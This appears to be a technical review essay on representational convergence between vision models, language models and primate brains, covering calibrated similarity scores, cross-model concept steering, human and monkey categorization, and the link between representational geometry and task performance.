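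Agreement between vision and language models appeared mainly in later layers, as expected if it depends on abstract codes, but it was never highest in the final layer. About 100 dimensions captured most of the agreement, although the language models use 1,536 to 5,120.

### Is global agreement ruled out?

Gröger and colleagues compared a local measure that ignores distances with global measures that depend on them, so either difference could explain their result. In *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026), You, Jang and colleagues tried to separate the two. For each network, they built a minimum spanning tree, the shortest set of links that connects all the items, and counted the links that two networks shared. This measure covers the whole collection but ignores the lengths of the links. Agreement on it generally rose with model size, even after calibration. When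 they also required the lengths to match, agreement weakened for both trees and neighbour lists. They conclude that networks agree on global structure but not on distances.

Shi and colleagues doubt that the trees add much. The trees always link each item to its nearest neighbour, and these links made up about 88% of those that vision and language models shared, so the tree score mostly repeats the neighbour score with k = 1.

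They also doubt that calibration has ruled out global agreement. Shuffled captions give the highest CKA in the layers that use the most dimensions. One such layer can raise the threshold for the whole model, even if the real agreement is in a different layer. Shi and colleagues measured how CKA changes with model size in four families of language models, using a rank correlation, which ranges from −1 to 1.

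| Family | Before calibration | After calibration |
|---|---|---|
| BLOOMZ | 0.89 | −0.02 |
| LLaMA-1 | 0.68 | −0.85 |
| OpenLLaMA | 0.88 | 0.18 |
| Pythia | 0.93 | 0.89 |

Calibration removed or reversed the trend in the three families where the chance level grew at least as fast as the score. Shi and colleagues also compared middle layers or last layers instead of searching for the best ones, and the calibrated trend kept its direction in all four families.

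This suggests that the global trend disappeared partly because of the method, but it doesn't establish that the trend is real. LLaMA-1 and OpenLLaMA each had only three sizes, too few for a significant result. Scaling the activations differently reversed the trend in BLOOMZ's middle layers for both CKA and the neighbour score. Shi and colleagues conclude only that global convergence remains an open question.

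They also attribute the collapse in large collections at least partly to a change of scale, since the ten nearest neighbours are much closer to the query when there are millions of items. Koepke and colleagues interpret the collapse similarly. The remaining disagreement is over whether sharing only the coarse structure should count as convergence.

### Training on two descriptions of one scene

Balestriero and LeCun (2026), in *Proving and Improving the Platonic Representation Hypothesis with JEPAs*, approach the question from the other side and ask when two networks must agree. Their networks learn to give similar codes to two inputs that form a pair, with an extra term that prevents collapse. They prove that an image network and a text network learn the same codes, up to a rotation, under these conditions:

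- The world has a finite number of states, and each image or text identifies its state.
- The pairs in both kinds of data relate the same states of the world.
- Training reaches the best possible solution, and that solution is unique apart from rotations.

If the pairs relate the same states, the two networks are solving the same problem in different notation, so they must have the same solution.

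When a network is trained to match pairs of captions, its representation depends on how the pairs are made. Two masked copies of one caption share their wording as well as their scene, so the network can match them by their wording. Two people's captions for one photograph share little except the scene. Balestriero and LeCun tested this with small text networks trained on the same captions, and estimated how much of each network's representation depended on the scene. The share was 80% for a network trained to match different captions of the same photograph, 66% for one trained to match masked copies of the same caption, and 61% for one trained to predict the next word.

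They then trained a text network with 109 million parameters on descriptions of 940 million web images. It reached a neighbour score of 0.184 with DINOv2 on the original Wikipedia items, compared with 0.154 for Qwen2.5-72B, a language model about 660 times larger. On the same texts, next-word prediction needed 42 times as many samples as training on pairs of descriptions to reach a score of about 0.11.

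This is good evidence that agreement depends on the training objective as well as on scale. It is weaker evidence that a text network arrives at visual concepts on its own. An image-captioning system wrote two of the three descriptions of each image, and the images determined which descriptions belonged together, so the text network received a good deal of visual information indirectly. Real captions also violate the theorem's first condition, because one caption can describe many photographs.

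### Carrying a word from one network to another

Similarity scores compare what networks represent, but they don't show whether the shared structure affects what the networks do. Murphy and Brostow (2026), in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space*, tested this by moving concepts between models. For a word t and a layer ℓ, they compute

v_t = J_ℓᵀ u_t,

where u_t is the list of weights that turns the final layer's activations into a score for the word, and J_ℓ describes how a small change in layer ℓ affects the final layer, averaged over many texts. The vector v_t is the direction in layer ℓ that most increases the model's tendency to produce the word.

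The experiment then had four steps:

1. They computed these vectors for 1,446 words in Llama-3.1-8B, a language model trained only on text, and in Qwen3-VL-2B, which answers questions about images.
2. They found the rotation that best laid one set of vectors over the other.
3. They took the vector for "elephant" minus the vector for "dog" in Llama, neither of which they had used to find the rotation, and rotated it into Qwen3-VL.
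4. They added the result to the image patches of a photograph of a dog.

Qwen3-VL then answered "elephant" instead of "dog". The effect was limited to the part of the image where they added the vector.

Using a rotation to map vectors from one language model to another recovered 92% of the steering effect of the best linear map, which can also stretch and skew the vectors. A rotation preserves all lengths and angles, so its success with new words suggests that the models have more in common than which vectors are close to each other, at least for the directions that affect their output.

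Qwen3-VL had learned from images paired with text, so its agreement with Llama could have come from that training. Murphy and Brostow therefore repeated the test with 19 vision transformers trained only to sort photographs into ImageNet's 1,000 categories. They fitted the rotation on nearly 600 category names and tested it on 120 others. A language model's vector for a new category raised that category's score above almost all the rest, and vectors from the vision transformers also steered language models.

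This is stronger evidence than a neighbour score because it involves an intervention and because the vision transformers were trained without text. However, they were trained on photographs that people had labelled with categories matching English nouns, which would make it easier for the two kinds of network to agree. The same test on a network trained without labels or text would be more informative, but the method needs an output for each word or category.

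### What the shared dimensions stand for

Philosophers have questioned what these scores can show about concepts. *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) accepts that networks trained on different kinds of data agree, but rejects the further claim that they are converging on reality, arguing that the world's events are not themselves a representation. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) raises the disjunction problem. If a code is active for mugs and also for some bowls, it might stand for "mug" and sometimes activate in error, or it might stand for "mug or bowl". Even if two networks shared the code exactly, their agreement wouldn't settle which meaning is right.

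In *Characterizing universal object representations across vision models*, Mahner, Lam and colleagues (2026) isolated what 162 vision models share and asked people what it looks like. They used 22,248 photographs of 1,854 kinds of object. For each model, they computed how similar each pair of photographs was in the layer before the output, then broke the resulting table into 50 dimensions. Each photograph has a weight of zero or more on every dimension. For example, one dimension might have high weights for food and another for anything red.

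They matched each dimension with its counterpart in every other model and averaged the agreement,

U = (1/(M − 1)) Σ cos²(w, w′),

where M is the number of models, w is the list of weights for the dimension, and w′ is the list for its counterpart in another model. After a correction for chance, scores ranged from almost 0 to 0.54. Separate runs of the analysis on a single model typically agreed at 0.84, so even the most widely shared dimensions were far from identical across models.

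People then looked at the 64 photographs with the highest weights on each of 1,059 dimensions. They found no clear theme in 78% of the dimensions least shared between models and 4% of the most shared. About 80% of the most shared dimensions had a theme based on meaning, alone or combined with a common appearance. Differences between object categories accounted for about 78% of the variation in weights in the most shared tenth of dimensions, compared with about 29% in the least shared tenth.

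This is some of the most direct evidence that separately trained networks converge on the same concepts, but it also shows that the convergence is partial. The least shared dimensions contributed as much to a model's overall pattern of similarities as the most shared ones did, which means that much of what a network represents is specific to that network.

Neither size nor performance explained which models had more widely shared dimensions. A model's average score correlated at −0.04 with its ImageNet accuracy and 0.08 with its number of parameters. Mahner and colleagues also found no significant effect of architecture, or of training on a much larger version of ImageNet. Models with higher scores were better at predicting human judgements and monkey brain activity.

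In one controlled comparison of ResNet-50 networks trained on the same images for different tasks, those trained to recognise objects or scenes had the most widely shared dimensions, and those trained on tasks about flat image properties had the least widely shared. All of these networks scored low compared with the full set. Several other comparisons used only a few models, so they could have missed moderate effects.

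Huh and colleagues, by contrast, found that among 78 vision models, those that solved more tasks were more alike. Their set included dozens of small networks trained on artificial images, and they measured performance on 19 tasks instead of one. Better models may therefore be more alike when the comparison includes poor models, but not when all the models are already good at recognising objects. The photographs may matter too. Mahner and colleagues used pictures of everyday objects, which favour the categories people find useful, and most of the models had learned from data that people had collected with similar categories in mind.

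## Do networks' concepts match those of people and other primates?

Networks may agree with one another because they learn from similar photographs with similar labels. People and monkeys learn to see in other ways, so comparing networks with them is a more independent test of whether the networks' categories are natural. Mahner and colleagues found that models whose dimensions are widely shared are better at predicting both human judgements and monkey brain activity, the two standard benchmarks.

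### The odd-one-out task

In the odd-one-out task, a person looks at three pictures, say a mug, a teacup and a tractor, and picks the one least like the others. Nobody tells them which property to use. Picking the tractor implies that the person sees the mug and the teacup as the most similar pair. Thousands of such choices reveal how people group things.

A network can do the same task without extra training. Muttenthaler, Greff and colleagues (2024), in *Aligning Machine and Human Visual Representations across Abstraction Levels*, work out its answer as follows:

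1. Run the three images through the network to get their activations xᵢ, xⱼ and xₖ.
2. Compute the similarity of each pair, such as Sᵢⱼ = xᵢ · xⱼ.
3. Turn the three similarities into probabilities with a softmax, so that the probability of i and j being the closest pair is exp(Sᵢⱼ) / [exp(Sᵢⱼ) + exp(Sᵢₖ) + exp(Sⱼₖ)].
4. Take the image outside the most probable pair as the odd one out.

If the similarity is 2 for the mug and teacup and 0 for the other two pairs, the network picks the tractor with probability e²/(e² + 2) ≈ 0.79.

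Random guessing matches a person's choice a third of the time. Perfect agreement is impossible because people disagree with one another. For THINGS, a collection of photographs of 1,854 kinds of object, the highest achievable agreement is about 67%.

A high score shows that distances in the network resemble human ones, but not why they do. A mug and a teacup look alike and belong to the same category, so either fact could explain why a network places them close together. A goldfish, an orange and a wolf make a better test of abstraction, because the goldfish is the same colour as the orange but is an animal like the wolf.

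### Comparing a network with a brain

Representational similarity analysis compares two systems through their tables of similarities. Researchers measure how similar a brain's responses are for every pair of images, do the same for a network's layer, and correlate the two lists of values. They often use the rank correlation

ρ = 1 − 6 Σ d² / [n(n² − 1)],

where n is the number of pairs and d is the difference between a pair's ranks in the two lists. Four images make six pairs. If the network swaps the two most similar pairs and ranks the rest as the brain does, ρ = 1 − 12/210 ≈ 0.94. The method needs no match between individual neurons and units, and it works equally well with human judgements in place of brain responses.

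The other common method is regression. For each recorded neuron, researchers fit

r̂(x) = w · h(x) + b,

where h(x) is the layer's activations for image x and r̂(x) is the predicted response. They fit w and b on some images and test the prediction on others. The score is the share of the variation in the neuron's responses that the prediction accounts for, usually for whichever layer does best.

Fitting a network to brain data makes a high score harder to interpret. *Diverse Deep Neural Networks All Predict* reports that, once trained and fitted, every architecture tested predicted responses in each visual area equally well. The same networks could account for primary visual cortex, which responds to edges, because the fit gave more weight to early layers. A high score therefore shows that the network contains information shared with the brain area, but not that this information is abstract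 or that the network relies on it.

### Networks miss the broad categories

Muttenthaler and colleagues suspected that networks capture fine distinctions, such as those between dog breeds, better than broad relations, such as dogs and fish both being animals. To test this, they collected odd-one-out choices from 473 people on three kinds of triplet. Coarse triplets span very different categories, fine triplets stay within one, and class-boundary triplets test whether a viewer can tell where a category ends. The table shows how often networks agreed with the majority of people, before and after the training described below.

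| Triplets | Networks before | Networks after | One person with the majority |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coarse | 36.1–57.4% | 65.7–68.6% | 61.9% |
| Fine | 46.0–62.9% | 58.9–62.9% | 65.9% |
| Class boundary | 70.4–93.7% | up to 93.2% | 89.2% |

A supervised ViT-B scored 36.1% on the coarse triplets, barely better than guessing. It placed lizards near some plants and fruits that had similar textures, colours or backgrounds. A larger supervised transformer scored highest of all on class boundaries (93.7%), which classifiers are trained to separate. So a network can distinguish a thousand categories accurately without grouping them into broad categories like "animals" and "plants".

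Networks may already contain much of the structure that these scores suggest is missing. Muttenthaler and colleagues took the activations of SigLIP, an image-text model, and learned a single linear transformation to fit people's choices on THINGS. The transformed activations agreed with people 61.7% of the time, not far below the ceiling. A linear transformation can only stretch, rotate and mix existing directions, so SigLIP's activations must have contained most of the necessary information.

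### Teaching a network the human hierarchy

The transformed SigLIP then served as a teacher for other networks. The procedure had four steps:

1. Fit x′ = Wx + b to the human choices, including how uncertain people were about each triplet. A penalty keeps W close to a plain rescaling, so that fine distinctions survive.
2. Run ImageNet photographs through the teacher, sort them into broad clusters, and draw triplets with two images from one cluster and one from another.
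3. Record the teacher's three probabilities p for each triplet.
4. Train a student network to produce matching probabilities q by minimising Σ p log(p/q), with a penalty for moving its weights far from their original values.

Researchers can thereby generate as many training examples as they want from a modest set of human choices. The students improved most on the coarse triplets, where they ended up above the human figure. They could exceed it because they learned to predict the majority's choice, which is less erratic than any one person's. Their uncertainty on coarse triplets also became more closely correlated with how long people took to answer, with correlations of 0.48 to 0.51, compared with at most 0.18 before.

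The students also generalised better. When a classifier learned each category from one labelled image, accuracy rose in 32 of 40 combinations of network and dataset, and DINOv2's accuracy on pets rose 2.7-fold. All the networks improved on tests where the training and test images came from different subgroups of a category, such as learning "dog" from some breeds and being tested on others. On ImageNet-A, a set of photographs that networks tend to misclassify, accuracy rose by up to 9.5 percentage points.

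This experiment changes the representation and then measures the effect, so it gives better evidence than a correlation would that human-like structure is useful. However, a student that imitates SigLIP can also learn other information from it, which could account for some of the extra accuracy. The evidence is clearer for similarity judgements. When an aligned network and an unaligned baseline disagreed, every participant agreed with the aligned network more often than with the baseline.

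Muttenthaler and colleagues accept that human judgements are an imperfect target. People's groupings depend on context, may differ between cultures and contain contradictions.

### Which rules can monkeys learn?

Monkeys have visual systems much like ours but no language, so they can help show which human categories depend on vision alone. But it is hard to tell what rule an animal has learned. Wang (2026), in *Visual Categorization*, gives the example of a flamingo in one group and a tuna in the other. The rule could be "bird or fish", "flies or swims", or "pink or grey". Showing the animal a penguin would distinguish the first two rules, since a penguin is a bird that swims.

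In *A battery of image classification challenges reveals shared and distinct object categorization*, Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2026) trained three macaques on more than ten such rules. An object appeared on a touchscreen attached to the monkey's cage, and the monkey dragged it to one of two boxes. It received juice if it chose the correct box. Nothing on the screen indicated the rule, which stayed the same until performance levelled off.

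The monkeys learned to separate animate from inanimate things in a few days, reaching about 90% on 96 training images, and then sorted new images correctly from the first exposure. They did the same for natural and artificial objects, mammals and other animals, humans and monkeys, and tools and electronics. They also applied rules to new images for indoor and outdoor scenes and for objects that are large or small in real life, whatever their size on the screen.

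Several controls make simple explanations unlikely. In tests with up to 3,683 images, the monkeys were about as accurate on kinds of object absent from training as on new pictures of familiar kinds (75–93% overall). When the researchers assigned kinds of object to the boxes at random, the monkeys learned more slowly and generalised poorly. Linear classifiers using low-level image features got only about 60% of the new images right, while those using deep networks got more than 90% right.

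The monkeys did poorly on two rules. One separated things related to fire, such as lighters and fire extinguishers, from things related to water, such as taps and bathtubs. The monkeys scored between 46% and 64% on new images, where guessing gives 50%. The other rule separated Eastern cultural objects, such as mooncakes, from Western ones, such as Easter eggs, and the monkeys scored at chance. Networks trained only on images also did poorly, scoring 53–75% on the fire and water rule and 46–60% on the cultural rule, whereas people were almost perfect on both.

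Zhang and colleagues then compared accuracy image by image across all the tasks. The monkeys' pattern was closest to that of networks trained without language, such as AlexNet, while the human pattern was closest to those of CLIP and SigLIP 2. The likely reason is that the successful rules are reflected in visible features. Most animals share some of these features, though no single one marks them all, and a visual system can learn the combination. A lighter and a fire extinguisher share few visible features and are connected mainly by what people do with them.

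### What does language add?

CLIP did better than chance on both of the rules that the monkeys failed, which suggests that captions supply connections that pictures don't show. But the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of language, because CLIP also trained on far more varied images than the ImageNet classifiers did. The monkeys grew up in a laboratory and had presumably never used a fire extinguisher or celebrated Easter, so they lacked the relevant experience as well as the words for it. A person who had never heard of either culture's festivals would probably fail the cultural rule too, even if they were fluent in another language. A fairer test would train two networks on the same images, one with captions and one without.

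Captions also don't guarantee human-like categories. Muttenthaler and colleagues tested Gemini 2.0 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which handle both text and images, on their three kinds of triplet. Both did about as well as the better vision models, or slightly better, but much worse than the networks trained on human-like similarities. Language seems to help most with categories defined by use or culture. A broad category such as "animate" can be learned from images alone, though a network may still give it little weight when judging similarity.

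Zhang and colleagues show that monkeys can extend the category of animacy to new cases, which is the kind of generalisation that most tests of networks also measure. They don't claim that the monkeys have a concept of animacy.

### Better classifiers stopped being better models of the brain

For several years, progress in computer vision also seemed to produce better models of the brain. *Better artificial intelligence does not mean better models of biology* (Linsley, Feng and Serre, 2025) describes how Yamins and colleagues found in 2013 and 2014 that units in networks trained to recognise objects responded much like neurons in the inferior temporal cortex of monkeys. More accurate networks were better at predicting the neurons' responses. A network trained only to classify objects matched the neurons more closely than one trained directly to predict their responses. These findings supported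 the idea that the visual system is organised around recognising objects.

Linsley and colleagues show that the relation later reversed. On Brain-Score, a public benchmark for models of the visual system, the best networks' predictions of the neurons' responses improved as accuracy on ImageNet rose to about 70%, where they explained about half of the variation. Networks with higher accuracy than that predicted the responses less well.

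The same reversal appeared when the researchers tested hundreds of networks on recordings from monkeys looking at different parts of natural photographs. On ImageNet, 111 networks matched human accuracy and four exceeded it. One of those four, EVA-02 from 2023, predicted the neurons' responses no better than MobileNetV3, a small network from 2019. Higher accuracy and more training data were associated with better predictions among the less accurate networks, but no design choice they examined made a difference among the more accurate ones.

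Linsley and colleagues think the best classifiers now rely on cues that primates don't use. In an online game, people marked the parts of photographs they considered most useful for recognising the object. The researchers compared these marks with maps of the pixels that most affected each network's decision. Agreement was highest for a ResNet-50 trained to resist images altered to fool it. It was lower for more accurate networks, some of which used backgrounds or watermarks.

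They also trained networks to base their decisions on the regions that people had marked. This made the networks better at predicting the responses of neurons in the inferior temporal cortex, so current architectures can become more brain-like if training rewards them for using the cues people use. This result is also the best evidence that cue choice contributes to the mismatch, since the trend across existing networks could have other causes.

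Studies that train networks systematically at different scales find a plateau rather than a decline. *Scaling Laws for Task-Optimized Models of the Primate Visual Ventral Stream* (2024) reports that the match with brain recordings levels off as models and datasets grow. *Multimodal Scaling Laws for Task & Data-Optimized Models of Visual Cortex* (2026) finds the same plateau with electrodes in the brain, brain scans and recordings from outside the skull. Adding data and computation helped more than adding parameters, but with strongly diminishing returns. Linsley and colleagues may have found a decline because they drew their trend through the best performers from a decade of varied designs. In both cases, higher accuracy on ImageNet no longer brings a better model of visual cortex.

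Agreement with behaviour, by contrast, kept improving along with accuracy in the 2024 scaling study. This is compatible with the maps from the online game, because a network can make the same mistakes as people while relying on different parts of the picture.

### Is the match mostly texture?

Accuracy and brain prediction could also diverge because the match between networks and human vision never depended much on objects. *Shared texture-like representations, not global form, underlie deep neural network alignment* (August 2026) attributes that match to texture-like codes found in both. If so, a network could get better at recognising whole objects without predicting brain responses any better.

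An earlier experiment by Loke, Soerensen and colleagues (2024), *Deep Neural Networks Are Predictive of Neural Data Through Textures*, shows how such a claim can be tested. The researchers recorded electrical activity from the scalps of 57 people who saw each picture for a tenth of a second. The pictures were ordinary photographs, objects without their backgrounds, and synthetic textures that kept a photograph's local patterns but had no recognisable object. Five networks processed the same pictures. The researchers made a table of similarities for the people and for each network layer, then used regression to predict the human tables for new people and images.

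The networks' activations for ordinary photographs predicted people's brain responses to those photographs only slightly better than the networks' activations for the matching textures did. A high score on this test is therefore weak evidence that the brain and the network represent objects in the same way.

Scalp recordings may exaggerate the role of texture, though. *Scene segmentation processes drive EEG-DCNN alignment* found that early network layers predict these signals better than deep ones, and concluded that the signals mostly reflect how the brain divides up a scene. *Texture bias in primate ventral visual cortex* used a stricter test, recording from inside the brain, in the inferior temporal cortex of macaques. It varied shape, texture and pose separately, and its title indicates that texture matters there too.

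Monkeys' behaviour is harder to explain by texture. In Zhang and colleagues' experiments, the monkeys could apply the animate rule to silhouettes, which have no texture, but not to "texforms". These are pictures that keep textures and other mid-level features but are hard to recognise. Brain activity may carry a lot of information about texture even though the animal's decision depends on form. A regression score gives the most weight to whatever varies most in the recordings, which need not be what the animal uses to decide.

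The brain also copes without an object's usual appearance when it processes motion. Kar (2026), in *Primate vision reveals a missing principle for robust dynamic AI*, disrupted how objects looked in videos but preserved how they moved. People and neurons in the macaque inferior temporal cortex remained robust, while most networks trained to recognise the content of videos generalised poorly. Networks trained to predict what happens next did better and matched the neurons most closely. None of them reproduced the cortex's shift from early responses that depend mainly on appearance to later ones that encode motion regardless of appearance.

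### Where networks and visual cortex differ

Huh and colleagues proposed that networks are converging on a shared model of reality and suggested that the brain might be too. Mineault (2026), in *Platonic Representations in visual cortex*, accepts convergence as the default and argues that neuroscientists should therefore study the exceptions. The most obvious exception is that networks explain only about half of the variation in the responses of high-level visual neurons. That figure has hardly changed in ten years, and Mineault sees no sign that larger and more varied datasets will raise it.

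A less obvious exception appears when researchers reverse the regression and predict a network's units from neurons. Mineault reports that Muzellec and Kar found this direction harder. Suppose a network has one unit for shape, one for colour and one for a faint pattern that the brain ignores, while the neurons respond to mixtures of shape and colour. The network can then predict every neuron perfectly, but no combination of neurons can predict the pattern unit. Such extra units don't lower ordinary brain scores. Recording only a limited number of neurons can also make the reverse direction harder, so the gap is convincing only as far as the analysis accounts for this.

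Mineault suggests that many of the extra dimensions are brittle features that don't support generalisation. In line with this, Muzellec and Kar found that neurons predict a network's units better if the network has been trained to resist deceptive images.

There is also evidence that networks and brains have much in common. *Universal dimensions of visual representation* examined more than 200,000 dimensions in varied networks and found some that recur across designs and training tasks. These include both low-level image statistics and properties related to meaning, so networks share more than texture. Mineault explains the apparent conflict by arguing that methods of this kind mainly detect directions with high variance. A small common core can coexist with many weak dimensions peculiar to each network.

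Networks and brains may also differ in how variance is spread over directions. In the primary visual cortex of mice, the variance along the nth strongest direction falls roughly as 1/n^α, with α close to 1, and macaques have a similar value. At α = 1 the tenth direction has a tenth of the variance of the first, and at α = 2 it has a hundredth. Stringer and colleagues, whose measurements in mice Mineault cites, argue that 1 is a critical value. If variance fell more slowly, tiny changes in an image could alter the neural code abruptly, and if it fell faster, the code could represent less. According to Mineault, networks balance capacity and robustness differently from brains.

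Networks with equal brain scores can still be different models of the same neuron. The Kempner Institute's *Parametric Neural Control Differentiates Top Neural Network Models of Primate Visual Cortex* (2026) describes an experiment that used leading networks to design images meant to drive a monkey's neuron to each of 11 firing rates, some far beyond its normal range. Networks that had predicted the neurons' responses to existing images about equally well performed differently on this task.

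Networks also differ from macaques in how they encode an object's position. After someone watches steady motion for a while, a stationary object can appear shifted, although its image hasn't moved. Kar (2026), in *The macaque IT cortex but not current artificial vision networks encode object*, found that the position encoded in the macaque inferior temporal cortex shifted in the same way as the positions people reported. Image and video networks encoded the object's position accurately but showed no such shift. In this respect the cortex is further from the pixels than the networks are, because it encodes where the object appears to be.

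## Are networks with more abstract representations more capable?

One reason to want abstract representations in a network is to match the brain. A more practical reason is that they might make the network better at its tasks. This could mean three things: models with more abstract representations outperform other models, a single model performs better when its representation is more abstract, or making a representation more abstract improves performance.

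Only the last version makes abstraction a cause, and comparisons across models are a poor guide to it. Suppose that larger models are both more abstract and more accurate, and that size has a correlation of 0.8 with each. Even if abstraction does nothing for accuracy, the two will have a correlation of 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64. Researchers can remove the effect of size with a partial correlation,

r(g, a | p) = [r(g, a) − r(g, p) r(a, p)] / √{[1 − r(g, p)²][1 − r(a, p)²]},

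where g is the measure of the representation, a is accuracy and p is the logarithm of the number of parameters. In the example, this gives 0. But the formula removes only what someone has measured. Larger models usually learn from more data as well, and few studies have a good measure of that.

Comparing a model with itself keeps its size and training data constant, but an unusually hard question could make both the representation and the answer worse without either causing the other. An intervention avoids this problem if it changes how abstract the representation is without changing how much information the network has about the task.

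Comparisons across models have given mixed results so far. Networks with similar ImageNet accuracy can differ widely on visual anagrams, and language models' agreement with vision models correlates with scores on some benchmarks but not others. In intervention experiments, scrambling DINOv2's same-object signal hurt segmentation, and training on human-like similarities improved generalisation, but either intervention could have changed more than abstraction.

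### Effective dimension across 52 vision models

The largest recent comparison of this kind is by Yadav (2026), in *On the Relationship Between Representation Geometry and Generalization in Deep Neural Networks*. It uses effective dimension, which measures how evenly a layer's variation spreads over different directions:

EffDim = (Σᵢ λᵢ)² / Σᵢ λᵢ²,

where λᵢ is the variance along the ith principal direction of the activations. Four directions with a variance of 1 each give 16/4 = 4. Two directions with variances of 9 and 1 give 100/82 ≈ 1.2, because nearly all the variation lies along one of them. The calculation needs no labels.

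Effective dimension describes, at most, the shape of a representation. It does not measure abstraction in any of the four usual senses, since pure noise that is equally strong in every direction has the highest possible value. The question is whether a representation's shape correlates with accuracy.

Yadav studied 52 ImageNet classifiers from 13 families, with 1.2 to 306 million parameters and accuracies from 58.1% to 85.8%. A second measure, total compression, is log(d_L/d₁), where d₁ and d_L are the effective dimensions of the first and last layers. The table shows each measure's correlation with accuracy, using two sets of images to measure the geometry.

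| Measure | ImageNet | ImageNet, size removed | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10, size removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Effective dimension of last layer | 0.50 | 0.67 | 0.64 | 0.75 |
| Total compression | −0.65 | −0.71 | −0.64 | −0.72 |
| Number of layers | 0.64 | 0.61 | 0.57 | 0.52 |

Size alone evidently doesn't explain the relationship, since controlling for it strengthens the correlations for both geometric measures, but other differences between the networks could. Depth predicts performance on ImageNet about as well as the last layer's effective dimension does. Networks from the same family also have similar designs and training, so the 52 networks provide fewer than 52 independent tests.

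In the two geometric results, more accurate networks have a higher effective dimension in the last layer but a lower ratio of last-layer to first-layer dimension. These can both be true only if the first layer's dimension rises proportionally faster with accuracy. Part of what Yadav found therefore concerns the earliest layers, where we would least expect abstract codes.

In text models, the correlation reverses sign. Yadav fine-tuned eight models, including versions of BERT, to judge whether a sentence is positive or negative. Their accuracy had a correlation of −0.96 with effective dimension, and −0.90 after controlling for model size. ELECTRA-base had the lowest dimension (1.27) and the highest accuracy (95.3%), while BERT-tiny had the highest dimension (4.43) and the lowest accuracy (83.5%).

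The number of classes may explain the reversal. If a network sends every example of a class to one point and spaces the points for K equally common classes evenly, its effective dimension is K − 1, which is 1 for two classes and 999 for ImageNet's 1,000. A good two-class sentiment classifier should therefore have an effective dimension near 1, while a good ImageNet classifier can have a much higher one, so effective dimension alone would not show how good a network is.

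Yadav also reports a correlation of 0.69 between total compression and the last layer's effective dimension across 15 language models, including GPT-2 and Phi-2, but total compression is calculated from that dimension. Yadav did not measure the models' classification accuracy, so this result is not evidence about their capability.

### Does adding noise show a cause?

To test for causation, Yadav added random noise to the activations just before the output of three networks trained on CIFAR-10. In ResNet18, the strongest noise raised the effective dimension from 9.8 to 228.8 and lowered accuracy by 1.5 percentage points. In DenseNet121, the dimension rose by 666 and accuracy fell by 75.7 points. Across 21 measurements, the change in dimension and the change in accuracy correlated at −0.94. Three other kinds of noise gave similar results in ResNet18.

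The experiment doesn't justify the causal claim. Noise damages the information the classifier needs, which is enough to explain the loss of accuracy. It also raises the effective dimension, because independent noise of variance s² turns each λᵢ into λᵢ + s², which makes the variances more equal. As s² grows, the effective dimension approaches the number of units. Because noise causes both changes, accuracy would fall as dimension rose even if dimension had no effect on accuracy.

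The relationship is also reversed here, with higher effective dimension going with lower accuracy, whereas it went with higher accuracy among the 52 classifiers. ResNet18 lost only 1.5 points of accuracy while its effective dimension rose 23-fold, which suggests that effective dimension matters very little.

In the opposite test, Yadav kept only the strongest directions in the same layer. Keeping 16 of the 512 directions lowered ResNet18's effective dimension by 1.0 and its accuracy by 0.02 points. Yadav counts this as an improvement in geometry that maintains accuracy, but accuracy would also stay the same if effective dimension had no influence on it. The test does show that a ten-category classifier needs very few directions.

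### A hidden switch in the rules

Zeng and Wang address the question more directly, because they measure whether a concept carries over and use a task in which carrying it over helps. The task is a text version of the one that Bernardi and colleagues gave to monkeys. In each session, a language model or a person sees four made-up words, such as "baf", "teq", "zir" and "dru", one at a time, and responds "left" or "right". Correct responses earn $25 or $5, depending on the word, and wrong ones earn nothing. Every 15 to 32 trials, the correct response to all four words reverses without warning.

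As with the monkeys, a correct response to an item that hasn't yet come up since the switch indicates inference. For example, if "baf" was left and "zir" was right, one failed "left" response to "baf" is enough to work out that "zir" is now left. The models don't write out any reasoning. Zeng and Wang give the open models the record of past trials and the current word, then compare the scores for "left" and "right" as the next word.

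They first discard sessions where performance just before the switches is no better than chance. A remaining session counts as "inference present" if responses to the second word after each switch are correct significantly more often than chance (p < 0.05), which takes at least 10 correct responses across 12 switches. A random guesser would pass about 2% of the time. A model with 9 correct responses would fail, so "inference absent" doesn't mean a model never infers.

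Only 16.2% of sessions from the open models met the criterion. The rate rose with size across 11 Llama and Qwen models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, and its correlation with the logarithm of size was 0.83. People met the criterion much more often, but 17 of the 58 participants were excluded for scoring below 80% overall, and the models were not filtered this way.

The figure of 0.83 links model size to inference and doesn't involve abstraction. Zeng and Wang found that larger models held more readable information about the context, but cross-condition generalisation and the abstraction score showed only positive trends with size. Across models, the study doesn't provide strong evidence that those with more abstract representations are better at inference.

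### The code for context when models infer

Zeng and Wang mainly compared sessions with and without inference. They took each model's activations just before the response and tested whether a classifier could identify the hidden context from them. To measure cross-condition generalisation, they trained the classifier on two of the four words and tested it on the other two.

| Measure for the hidden context | Inference absent | Inference present |
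|---|---|---|
| Ordinary decoding | 0.788 | 0.862 |
| Cross-condition generalisation | 0.754 | 0.850 |
| Abstraction score | 0.407 | 0.495 |

The code for the displayed word hardly differed between the two groups. Classifiers identified the word with over 99% accuracy in both, even when they were trained in one context and tested in the other. The sessions with inference had a better code only for context, the variable that the task required the model to infer. The word's identity was already clear in the lower third of the layers, while the code for context became stronger and more abstract with depth.

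We would expect these results if an abstract code helps. But ordinary decoding rose almost as much as cross-condition generalisation, so the models may have inferred more often because they had more information about the context, whatever its format. Bernardi and colleagues had the same difficulty interpreting the monkeys' mistakes.

Zeng and Wang also compared sessions pooled from all the open models, and they don't mention matching sessions by model when they describe the statistical test. Larger models supplied more of the sessions with inference, so some of the difference in geometry may be due to model size.

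A code for context can generalise across conditions even in the absence of inference. Just before the current word appeared, cross-condition generalisation was already about 0.90 in sessions without inference, compared with 0.93 in the others. The analysis uses correct trials from the whole session, many of them long after a switch, when plenty of evidence about the context has accumulated. It doesn't measure how quickly the code changes right after a switch, which is what matters for inference.

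### Imposing the geometry

In one of two experiments that changed the models, Zeng and Wang fine-tuned them on new sessions of the same task, with different made-up words, to predict the correct responses and outcomes. The share of sessions in which the models showed inference rose from 16.2% to 76.1%. The abstraction score for context rose from 0.481 to 0.638, or about 33%, and cross-condition generalisation rose from 0.591 to 0.666, or about 13%. Learning the task produced a more abstract code even though the training didn't directly reward one. This doesn't show that the more abstract code improved performance, because training on a task can improve both separately.

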